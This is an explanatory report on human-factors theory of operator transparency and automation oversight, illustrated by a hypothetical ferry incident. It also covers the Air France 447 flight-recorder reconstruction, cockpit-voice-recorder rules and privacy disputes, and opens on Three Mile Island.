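# Transparency and explainability as safety requirements for operators of complex automated systems

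## Why operators need to understand the systems they supervise

Transparency and explainability affect how safely people can supervise automated systems. Transparency is how far the person in charge can see a system's state, goals, reasoning and limits. Explainability is how far someone can give the reasons for a particular output in a form a person can use. Both matter most where a machine does nearly all the work while a human operator watches it and has to take over when it fails. Pilots, reactor crews, drivers of partly automated cars and people who oversee AI agents all do this kind of work. Most of the theory comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, and much of it is older than modern AI.

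Suppose a two-engine ferry is crossing a channel on a hazy night with one officer on the bridge. The autopilot has kept the ship on its planned track for forty minutes, and the officer has had nothing to do. During that time, a clogged filter has been restricting fuel to the left engine. The right engine now pushes harder, which swings the bow to the left, and the autopilot has been countering the swing with more and more right rudder. The chart display still shows the ship exactly on its track. Then the rudder reaches its 35-degree limit, an alarm sounds, the autopilot disconnects, and the ferry begins to turn left towards a sandbank two minutes away. The officer turns the wheel to the right, but this does nothing because the rudder is already as far right as it goes. She needs to cut power to the right engine.

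The sandbank is also closer than it should be. Fifteen minutes earlier, a second program, an image-recognition model trained on video of shipping, labelled a patch of light in the haze as a fishing boat and moved the track 200 metres to the left to avoid it.

Three safety requirements follow from this. The officer must be able to understand what the automation is doing during the two minutes, and preferably during the forty minutes before them. Investigators must later be able to reconstruct what happened from stored rudder angles, engine readings, alarm times and camera images, as they do with flight recorders on aircraft. And the automation must signal when its output becomes unreliable. The autopilot's output became unreliable once the rudder was nearly at its limit, and the image model's did in haze unlike its training video. Besides warning the officer at the time, the signal helps the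 developer find the system's limits before another ferry sails with the same software.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The officer has not been careless. The standard account of how people end up in her position is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She based her argument on other people's findings rather than her own experiments.

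Designers who think operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, and they were not chosen because they make a sensible job for a person.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill at the controls. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. The sense of how much to move a control, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may have become a novice again. Operators take over when something has already broken, which is when the job requires more skill and fewer distractions than usual.

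Operators find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. "Ironies of Automation" notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In that time they formed predictions and partly made decisions, which a page of readings can't replace. The ferry officer has only two minutes to do the same.

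Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can detect problems, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. The more serious difficulty, she argued, is that no person can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was given the job for deciding faster and weighing more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear how far that assessment can be trusted.

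Two of her recommendations amount to an early transparency requirement. She warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, as on the ferry, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

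She was sceptical about displays, though, and later enthusiasts tend to overlook her doubts. Showing the operator the correct range for each variable does not help if failures are so rare that nobody looks, and a computer that can calculate the range could do the checking itself. She even wondered whether operators might learn less about the process from a display they take in without effort than from a clumsier one. Her argument also implies that operator understanding is a safety requirement only where the operator has time to use it. When failures develop within seconds, no operator can work out what is happening, and only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

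Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, looked back over forty years and found that Bainbridge's observations still held, with reports of lost skill from aviation and partly automated driving. Controlled evidence on skill is more limited than the fame of Bainbridge's argument suggests, at least for adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, none of which measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

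*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the whole field starts from the wrong picture of the operator. It says that training, procedures, design and automation all treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, even though they would rarely work without it. Bainbridge had similarly found it ironic that operators are trained to follow instructions and then kept in the system to supply intelligence. On the ferry, a screen showing only the instruction "reduce right engine" would have saved the ship that night, but it would have left the officer no better prepared for a fault that no designer had foreseen.

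### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge described what the operator lacks but gave no way to measure it. The engineer Mica Endsley provided one with the concept of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses her definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

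On the ferry, level 1 is noticing that the rudder is far over to the right and that the left engine has lost power. Level 2 is understanding that these two facts are connected, and that the ship has a fault even though its track is straight. Level 3 is realising that the rudder will reach its stop in a few minutes and that the ship will then turn towards the bank. When the alarm sounds, the officer knows only that the bow is swinging, which is part of level 1, and has to work out the rest.

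Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have stopped following the process and are slow to find a fault and take control. Endsley and Esin Kiris set out the causes in 1995. As Endsley summarises them, poor displays leave out information the operator needs, vigilance fades and complacency sets in, and people who only watch are less mentally engaged than people who act. Better displays would not remove the third cause, because the operator would still only be watching.

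Endsley later generalised the problem as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. If she is right, improving the automation makes failures rarer but also makes operators worse at handling them.

Operators are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 per cent believed the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Some drivers may have been right to report both better awareness and more complacency, since a driver who is not steering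 has more time to look around. Misjudging awareness is still a safety problem, because operators who do not realize they have lost track carry on as before instead of slowing down and gathering information. For the same reason, a survey in which operators call a system easy to understand is weak evidence that they understand it.

Another remedy, aimed directly at the loss of engagement, is to hand work back to the operator from time to time. Johnson found that adaptive automation modestly improved measures related to safety, such as catching critical events and recovering from failures, by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). According to some of the studies, it also carries a new risk, that operators may fail to anticipate changes in which tasks are theirs.

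### Knowing which mode the automation is in

Operators need to know which mode an automated system is in, because the mode determines how the system responds to a given input. Suppose a ferry's autopilot has one dial and two modes. Turning the dial to 10 swings the bow ten degrees in heading mode but moves the planned route ten metres sideways in track mode. An officer who is wrong about the mode will set the dial to the intended number but get the wrong result, and the dial will not show the error. This risk has a longer history in aviation than at sea.

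Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, used the term "mode awareness" for knowing which mode is active and what the automation will do in it. When operators lack this knowledge, they encounter "automation surprises," in which the system follows its rules but doesn't match their mental model, or understanding of how it behaves. Endsley notes that these surprises tend to occur in rare conditions, when operators have the least practice at resolving them.

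A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a "possible" example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree angle is roughly 880 feet per minute, so the mistake would have made the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast as intended. What the crew believed has to be inferred, because no instrument measures it.

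Mode awareness is a narrow part of situation awareness, but it may be the most useful part for a designer because it is specific. An engineer who learns that the same dial position can mean two different things can change the dial, whereas a complaint that the officer "lacked awareness" doesn't identify anything to change.

### Trust that matches capability

Operators understand only part of what a system is doing and rely on trust for the rest. In the standard account, published in 2004, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that trust should match what the system can do. People who trust a system too much stop checking it, while those who trust it too little switch it off or ignore its warnings.

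*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) summarises Lee and See's three bases of trust as purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers meant the system to do. The autopilot was designed to hold a track, not to find engine faults. Process is how the system works. The autopilot uses rudder to cancel any sideways push, whatever the cause. Performance is the system's record, which in this case was forty faultless minutes. The officer could see only the performance, which the fault was not affecting. If she had known the process, she might have asked how much rudder the autopilot was using to hold the track.

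*Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) collects evidence from road, air, sea and rail on people who trust automation too much or too little. In one driving study, 28 per cent of participants crashed in a conflict that the automation did not handle, mainly because they trusted the car too much. As an example of too little trust, the paper describes a 1987 train accident near Baltimore in which the crew ignored visual and audible warnings. A ship simulator study, however, found no correlation between trust and the time cadets took to recognise an autopilot failure, and the cadet who trusted the autopilot most was the quickest.

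It remains hard to say how common over-trust is. The same review states that 77 per cent of incidents in a NASA database of aviation safety reports relate to overreliance on automation, but it also cites an analysis of 143 episodes from that database in which overreliance accounted for 2.77 per cent of situation awareness errors. The two figures count different things, but they are so far apart that neither is a safe estimate of the problem.

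### What to show: the agent transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which uses Endsley's three levels to set out what a display should tell an operator about an "agent", a system that acts with some independence. As Bhaskara describes it, level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and risks it has taken into account. Level 3 covers its projection of what will happen, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

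Ten minutes before the alarm, a display built on this model might have shown the ferry's officer something like this:

| Level | Autopilot | Image-recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State, goals, actions | Holding track. Rudder 28° right, limit 35°. | Track moved 200 m left. |
| 2. Reasoning | Rudder is cancelling a pull to the left. Left engine well below right engine. | Possible small boat on the old track. |
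| 3. Projection and uncertainty | Rudder reaches its limit in about 10 minutes. Ship then turns towards the sandbank. | Detection uncertain: haze. |

If the officer had seen the middle row, she could have reduced the right engine, sent someone to look at the left one, and questioned the boat. She would have had little use for that row in the last two minutes. Chen and colleagues say that an operator may not need all three levels, and that the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough when time is short.

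Bainbridge's objection also applies to the table, because after half an hour of calm the officer may not be reading it. The model is a guide to what belongs on the screen, but it does not specify which line should trigger a sound, or how early. On the ferry, that choice probably matters more than the wording.

### Rules that someone wrote and rules that nobody wrote

The two columns of the table look alike, but engineers would have to fill them in very different ways. The autopilot follows a rule that a person wrote, roughly of this form:

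rudder angle = *a* × (present error) + *b* × (sum of past errors)

Here the error is how far the ship is from where it should be, and *a* and *b* are constants that the designers chose. As the left engine weakens, the second term grows to cancel the pull, so the present error stays close to zero and hides the problem, which is the camouflage Bainbridge described. Designers can also see from the formula what to put on the screen, namely the size of the second term or simply the rudder angle. In a large system with hundreds of such rules, deciding what to show is hard, but designers at least have the rules to choose from.

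Nobody wrote a rule for the image model about what a fishing boat looks like. Training adjusted a very large number of internal values until the model's labels matched those on the training video. Endsley points out that even developers often do not know which features of a scene a learned model is using, or where it will stop working. Users have to form a mental model of the system from experience. This mental model is often wrong, and an update can make it out of date. Some of Endsley's remarks about what AI could not do in 2023 no longer hold, but her point about opacity does not depend on them. Her conundrum also implies that a more capable model is harder to supervise.

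In ordinary engineering, transparency means selecting and displaying facts that the designers already have. Explaining a learned model requires first producing an account of its behaviour, and that account can be wrong. Endsley lists several ways to produce one: fitting a simpler model that approximates the original, altering the input to see how the output changes, or drawing a heatmap over the parts of an image that most influenced the output. She judges that these have often been more useful to developers than to users. Older AI avoided this difficulty; MYCIN, an early expert system, ran on written rules and could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. However, the National Academies committee reports that such printouts were criticised for reflecting a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation for people.

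The committee distinguishes the two terms mainly by time. Display transparency shows what the system is doing in real time, while explainability provides the reasons for an action or recommendation afterwards. The committee also states, as its opinion, that in fast-moving work explanations will help mostly by improving the operator's mental model for next time, and that decisions in the moment will depend on the display. Both distinctions are useful. The officer needed the rudder angle while the ship was still moving, whereas an explanation of why the system mistook a patch of haze for a fishing boat would mostly have helped the developer the following week.

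### What the theory predicts, and what it leaves open

None of these papers lists tests, but together their ideas imply several predictions that experiments and accident reports could contradict.

- Operators who can see the automation's state, reasons and projections should catch more of its errors, without following its good advice any less.
- Most of the benefit should appear when the automation fails. A trial in which nothing goes wrong can hardly detect it.
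- Accidents with automation should often turn on a false belief about its mode or state, and not only on clumsy handling after the takeover.
- Information about uncertainty should help only if it follows the system's real reliability. If stated confidence stays high while accuracy falls, which is a failure of calibration, the officer would be better off without the number.
- An explanation should improve decisions only if it helps the person tell a right output from a wrong one. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust while adding no meaningful information. On Lee and See's account that is a step backwards.

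The theory gives good reasons to think understanding matters, but its main weakness is that it offers almost no guidance on how much information is enough. Bhaskara reviewed the five studies that had varied the level of transparency by 2017 and found no clear answer on either the amount or the type of information to provide. The studies also defined the levels differently. The highest level added the agent's uncertainty about its own plan in one study and the age of the report the agent had relied on in another. These are different kinds of information, so the two "high transparency" levels cannot be placed on one scale.

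Specialists disagree about when to explain a system to its operators. According to the National Academies, some expect real-time displays to become more important with systems that learn, because operators' mental models will go out of date. Others think operators in demanding conditions will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it runs, so they will have to come to understand it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews.

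This makes the theory harder to refute than it should be. If extra information improves performance, the theory's defenders can say that operators needed it, and if performance gets worse, they can say that operators were overloaded. An experiment tests the theory only if the researchers decide beforehand which information the task requires and how much time operators have to use it.

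## How flight recorders let investigators rebuild an accident

After most fatal air crashes, no crew member survives to be interviewed, so investigators must base any claim about what the crew misunderstood on recordings. Airliners carry a flight data recorder (FDR), which stores measurements of the aircraft's state and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR), which stores speech, alarms and other sounds.

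### What the two recorders store

In the 1950s David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet jet airliner, proposed a crash-proof cockpit recorder and built a prototype. Voice recorders came into use in 1966 and held 30 minutes of sound, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

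The FDR stores numerical values for measured quantities called "parameters", such as airspeed, altitude or the position of a control. US rules require at least 88 parameters on newer airliners, and many aircraft record far more. The recorder samples each one at fixed intervals. Vertical acceleration changes fast, so US rules require eight samples a second, while airspeed needs only one. If an event starts and ends between two samples of a parameter, that parameter's data won't show it.

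The cockpit voice recorder records sound from the pilots' microphones and another microphone, usually on the panel above them. Besides speech and radio calls, it picks up engine noise, warnings, the landing gear moving and clicks. The FAA notes that investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed, system failures and when events happened. When the memory is full, the recorder writes over the oldest sound.

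Only a recorder's memory has to survive a crash. Manufacturers seal it in an armoured, heat-insulated unit, which current standards require to withstand an impact of 3,400 times gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. Each recorder also carries a beacon that sends out sound pulses under water. In 2009 the beacons had to last at least 30 days, and regulators have since raised the minimum to 90.

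### Finding the recorders of Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), documents each step of the reconstruction.

The search took almost two years, although the wreck lay only 6.5 nautical miles from the last position the aircraft had transmitted. Ships first towed underwater microphones through the area to listen for the beacons. They passed near the wreck on 22 and 23 June 2009, when the beacons should still have been transmitting, but picked up nothing. A longer-lasting beacon might therefore not have helped. Sonar searches of about 1,100 square kilometres that summer and about 6,300 the following spring also failed to find the wreck.

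The BEA then reviewed its assumptions and decided to search every area the earlier phases had not covered, starting within 20 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. On 2 April 2011, sonar images from an underwater vehicle showed debris on the seabed at a depth of 3,900 metres. The team raised the FDR's memory unit on 1 May and found the CVR the next day.

### Reading the memory

Both recorders reached the laboratory near Paris on 12 May. The FDR's memory board showed no visible damage. Technicians dried it in an oven for 36 hours, compared its electrical properties with those of reference boards, and read the chips one by one.

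The cockpit voice recorder was in worse condition. Investigators had to replace a cracked capacitor, a cracked resistor and two damaged chips before they could read it. The audio files were then a few dozen seconds too short and did not end with the crash. The markers that the manufacturer's reader uses to find the start and end of a recording were inconsistent. The BEA copied the raw contents of each chip, worked out the correct markers and put the sound back in order. By 15 May investigators had about 1,300 flight parameters and the last two hours of cockpit sound.

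Raw flight data is a string of binary digits, and a decoding document for the aircraft specifies which digits hold which parameter. Investigators also need to know exactly what each parameter measures, which isn't always what its name suggests. On one aircraft, the airspeed parameter normally held the speed shown on the left pilot's display. If that speed became invalid, the recorder switched to the right pilot's display without marking the change. The parameter for the flight director, which draws guidance bars on the pilots' displays, recorded whether the bars were visible, not whether a pilot had switched them on.

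Investigators then aligned the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second by matching alarms, mainly the stall warnings, which appear as a sound on the CVR and a change of value on the FDR. Some of the aircraft's computers had also stored fault messages without precise times, and investigators worked out when these occurred by comparing them with the aligned recordings.

### The last four and a half minutes

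The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying through cloud at night. The aircraft measured its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes.

| Time (UTC) | Flight data | Cockpit sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects. Left airspeed drops from about 275 to 60 knots. | Disconnection alarm. "I have the controls." |
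| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Pilot is pulling the nose up. | Stall warning sounds twice, each time for under a second. |
| 2:10:16 | Nose is on its way to 11 degrees up. | "We've lost the speeds." |
| 2:10:51 | Aircraft is near 37,500 feet and climbing. | Stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds. |
| About 2:11:42 | Aircraft is near 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Airspeeds become invalid. | Captain returns. Stall warning stops. |
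| 2:12:02 | Engines are well below full power. | "I have no more displays." "We have no valid indications." |
| About 2:12:17 | Pilot pushes the nose down. Airspeeds become valid again. | Stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | Last values: nose 16 degrees up, falling at 10,912 feet a minute. | Recording ends. |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal operation, the A330's flight computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which warns of a stall but does not prevent one.

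The two short stall warnings at the start show why investigators need both recorders. They lasted 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, and the FDR's stall warning parameter did not register them, but they are on the sound recording. The BEA calculated that, given the aircraft's real condition, the second should have lasted about two seconds longer. It probably stopped early because the warning's trigger point depends on speed, and with all three probes iced, the computers were using a speed that was far too low.

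The stall warning later went silent for a different reason. When all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops working. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors. On Air France 447 the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, so the warning stopped in a deep stall and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The warning system did not meet Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems fail obviously.

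The recordings do not establish that the returning alarm taught the pilot to pull up again. The warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and two of those times it came back as he pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of the pattern that would have taught him to do so.

### Checking the recordings against other evidence

Investigators usually compare the recorders with radar tracks and recordings of radio calls. Here neither covered the accident. Radar coverage had ended at 1:49, and the crew's last exchange with a controller was at about 1:35. The controller then asked them three times for an estimated time at a waypoint and got no answer. The crew never sent a distress call. The aircraft had also failed three times to connect to the Dakar control centre's data link. The controller's system in Dakar generated a virtual flight that followed the planned route after the real aircraft had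 crashed.

The aircraft had also sent automatic fault messages to its airline by data link. These were the best evidence available until the recorders were found, and most of them later agreed with the recorder data. But in 2009 the BEA had inferred from one message, about a missing symbol on the pilots' displays, that the crew had selected a different display mode. The FDR showed that they never did. Without it, the published account would have misstated which mode the crew had chosen, an error that matters a great deal in accidents involving mode awareness.

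The BEA then used simulation to separate the effects of the pilot's actions from those of the weather and possible faults. It fed the recorded control inputs into a mathematical model of the aircraft. Pitch and altitude changed mainly because of the pilot's inputs. Turbulence had only small effects, and altitude would have changed little without the pilot's inputs. A second simulation recalculated how the flight computers should have moved the tail surfaces. The recalculated movements were consistent with the recorded ones until the end of the flight, which is good evidence that the flight controls did what the pilot commanded.

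The first simulation covers only 54 seconds, up to 2:10:54, because its model relies on flight tests and no A330 had been tested in the conditions that followed. Airbus later made special flights to find out when a crew would feel buffet, the shaking that accompanies a stall. At an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, the test pilots found the buffet strong enough to deter them from going further. Air France 447 reached that angle at about 2:10:57, so its pilots probably felt heavy shaking from then on, although the recorder measured acceleration at the aircraft's centre of gravity and not at their seats.

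### What the crew could see

By this stage investigators knew the aircraft's movements very well, but they knew much less about what was on the pilots' displays. That gap is more serious than a gap in the movement data would be when the question is what the pilots understood.

The FDR stored the airspeeds shown on the left display and the standby instrument, but not the one shown to the pilot flying, who sat on the right. The BEA estimated his airspeed reading from fault messages and data in the memory of other computers. The right-hand probe iced up by 2:10:05 at the latest, thawed at least once after that, and was clear for good by 2:10:46 at the latest. Two different sequences of icing and thawing fit this evidence equally well. For most of the 40 seconds in which the pilot pulled the aircraft into the climb, investigators can only partly determine what speed he saw, if he was looking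 at the display.

The flight director bars vanished and reappeared several times. When they came back at 2:10:26, the system was in a mode with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute. Investigators could recalculate roughly where the bars had been and compare them with the pilot's inputs, but neither recorder can show whether he was following them.

A central screen listed faults and actions on seven lines. Nobody knows exactly what it displayed, because the crew could clear messages to reveal others, and the recordings do not show whether they did. The BEA reconstructed the screen by assuming they had cleared none. Three seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the screen would have shown no sign of an airspeed problem. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made a pilot fear flying too fast and pull the nose up. The recordings also lack the weather radar image,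 which makes the captain's decision not to fly around the storms hard to judge.

The recorded speech gives only limited help in explaining the pilots' actions. "We've lost the speeds" could refer to the airspeed itself or to the reference speeds marked beside it. After the first stall warning, the copilot on the left asked "What is that?", and the BEA could say only that he may have meant the warning. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do with the nose. The investigators listed several possible reasons why he kept pulling back, including stress, attention fixed on keeping the wings level, and an earlier wish to climb. After examining his seat, they largely ruled out a bad seating position, but they could not choose among the remaining reasons.

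Investigators read the recorders in three days and published the final report almost fourteen months later. During that time the BEA set up a separate human factors group of pilots, investigators, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, because the data showed what the pilots did but not why. The group's conclusions about surprise and overload are informed judgements and deserve less confidence than the recorded altitude.

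### Evidence lost before anyone could read it

Air France 447's recorders kept running until impact, but many investigations have less to work with. In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, therefore had no direct evidence of what the crew had perceived or how they had made their decisions.

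A panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the last two hours of sound, so it recorded over the emergency. Recordings of near misses are especially likely to be overwritten because the aircraft still has power and may keep flying. The FAA reports that the NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

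Jeju Air 2216, a Boeing 737, crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier, probably because they lost electrical power, so the most important minutes are missing. A backup battery could have kept the recorders running, whereas more memory would not have helped. The latest cockpit voice recorder designs have such a battery, according to the FAA.

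### The 25-hour rule

The FAA's final rule of 2 February 2026 raises the minimum CVR recording from 2 hours to 25 for newly built aircraft that must carry one. Europe has required this since 2021 for new aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, in line with a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The US rule also covers smaller aircraft. The duty to replace recorders on existing aircraft comes from a separate law of 2024. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of August 2026, sets out the dates for both:

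| Aircraft | Needs a 25-hour CVR |
|---|---|
| New: used by scheduled airlines, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| New: other aircraft of about 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| New: other aircraft below that weight | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing: used by scheduled airlines, or airliner types with 30 or more seats, including cargo versions | By 16 May 2030 |

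Fitting new aircraft with 25-hour voice recorders instead of 2-hour ones is cheap. The FAA found that the longer recorder costs at most $5,209 more per unit, and it estimated the total cost at $69.7 million over 20 years, or $6.6 million a year, after discounting at 7 per cent. Longer recordings are expected to reduce the risk of accidents by helping investigators make better recommendations. This benefit is plausible but hard to quantify, because it depends on whether anyone acts on what investigators learn.

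Twenty commenters, including the NTSB, objected that the rule left out existing aircraft. The FAA replied that Congress had already dealt with many of them and that the cost needed more study. It estimated that equipment for 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million, at $25,000 a unit. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would cost about $338 million at the same price, and the equipment maker L3Harris counted 8,243. The dispute matters mainly for business jets and other aircraft outside the 2024 law, whose owners can keep their two-hour recorders.

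### Who may hear the recordings

Cockpit audio is evidence about an accident, but it also records people at work and sometimes their deaths. US law forbids the NTSB to release it, so the agency publishes transcripts instead. The ban followed the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines flight 1141. According to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off and remarked that they were getting it on the recorder in case they crashed. The release of the audio after the crash embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then passed the ban.

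Pilots raised concerns again when the FAA proposed 25-hour recordings, because a recording that long includes earlier flights that had nothing to do with the accident. Their unions feared leaks, punishment and lawsuits. Some commenters expected crews to censor themselves, which would make flying less safe because pilots catch one another's mistakes by speaking up. The FAA answered that its rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It acknowledged that it has no control over what airlines do with recorders that are returned to them, and told pilots to take that up with the airlines. Its reply left pilots' fears about their employers largely unanswered and did not address self-censorship.

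In May 2026 the legal protection for cockpit recordings failed because people turned images published by the NTSB back into sound. The agency was investigating UPS flight 2976, a cargo aircraft that had crashed in Louisville the year before, killing 15 people. While trying to identify a ringing noise on the CVR, it published spectrograms, images that show how strong each sound frequency is from moment to moment. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, pointed out online that it should be possible to recover the sound from them. John McElhone, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools, and other people posted their own versions.

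The NTSB temporarily withdrew the public files of all its investigations. It had restored most of them by the time of the Spokane Public Radio report, with 41 still under review. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the posts "disgusting" and defended the ban as protecting privacy, investigations and grieving families. Manley said he understood the ban, but that the pilots sounded calmer in the audio than they had seemed to him in the transcript. If he is right, a transcript, which is normally all that outsiders have, can mislead them about the crew's state of mind.

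Cockpit video sharpens the same conflict. The French investigators recommended a camera aimed at the instrument panel after Air France 447, and the NTSB has asked for cockpit image recorders since 2000. Pilots' unions object that footage of a dying crew would eventually leak, that employers would use it for discipline, and that recording more parameters would be a better use of the money. Investigators reply that the camera can leave out faces and that the law can protect images as it protects sound. The legal assurance is less convincing after the UPS episode. The pilots also have a point about parameters, since recording the right-hand airspeed would have filled one of the largest gaps in the Air France case without filming anyone.

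### Why the recordings lead to changes

Pilots accept recorders partly because rules limit what investigators may do with them. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and excludes blame and liability. The BEA opened its inquiry under Annex 13 because the aircraft was registered in France. France was thus investigating a French airline and an aircraft made by Toulouse-based Airbus, and it depended on Airbus for simulations and test flights. Representatives from Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal took part and could comment on the draft, which offers some protection against national bias.

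Courts and police follow their own rules. One pilots' union told the FAA that some countries use cockpit recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13. Where that happens, a pilot who survives an accident has good reason to say little.

Recordings are also useful when there has been no accident. Many airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find hard landings, unstable approaches and other departures from normal flying, a practice called flight data monitoring. They usually take the data from a second, unprotected recorder that is easy to reach. Air France 447 carried one, but the crash damaged its disk so badly that investigators recovered almost no data from it.

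Data from flights that land safely can show how other crews handle the same fault, which an accident recording cannot. The BEA obtained recordings and crew reports from five airlines for 13 cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits, but none of the records showed a crew applying the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not recognise that their airspeed was unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and reports from a slightly larger set of events show that many crews thought it was inconsistent with the situation. These flights suggest that the Air France crew's confusion was normal, although their prolonged climb was not. Someone who had only the Air France recording might have blamed the accident on two unusually confused pilots.

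Before the accident, Air France had told its pilots about earlier airspeed incidents, but the BEA judged that the information had not been enough to make crews plan for blocked probes. For monitoring to help, people must look for hazards and then change training or equipment in response to what they find.

A flight recorder, like the activity log of an AI system, doesn't help the operator during the event. Air France 447's flight data recorder was storing an angle of attack above 40 degrees, but the pilots' displays did not show angle of attack. The flight computers had switched to the backup mode because a monitoring function designed to react to iced probes had triggered, and no cockpit message explicitly gave the reason. The aircraft sent fault messages to the airline's maintenance centre in Paris. Three hours after the crash, an officer there was asked what they meant and replied that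 the problem seemed to be in the Pitot probes.

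## Accident reports on operators who misread their automation

The recorders on Air France 447 did not establish what its pilots believed. Investigators can learn more about what operators believed when they survive to answer questions, as they did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, on Asiana flight 214 and in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft died, but the recordings show them struggling against a function that nothing in the cockpit identified.

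### Three Mile Island: the light showed a command

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically. Ten seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough that the valve should have closed, and the control system cut the power holding it open. But the valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

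A light on the control panel went out when the power to the relief valve went off. The light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position, but the operators thought the unlit light meant that the valve had shut. The plant had installed the light as a safety improvement after the relief valve stuck open about a year earlier.

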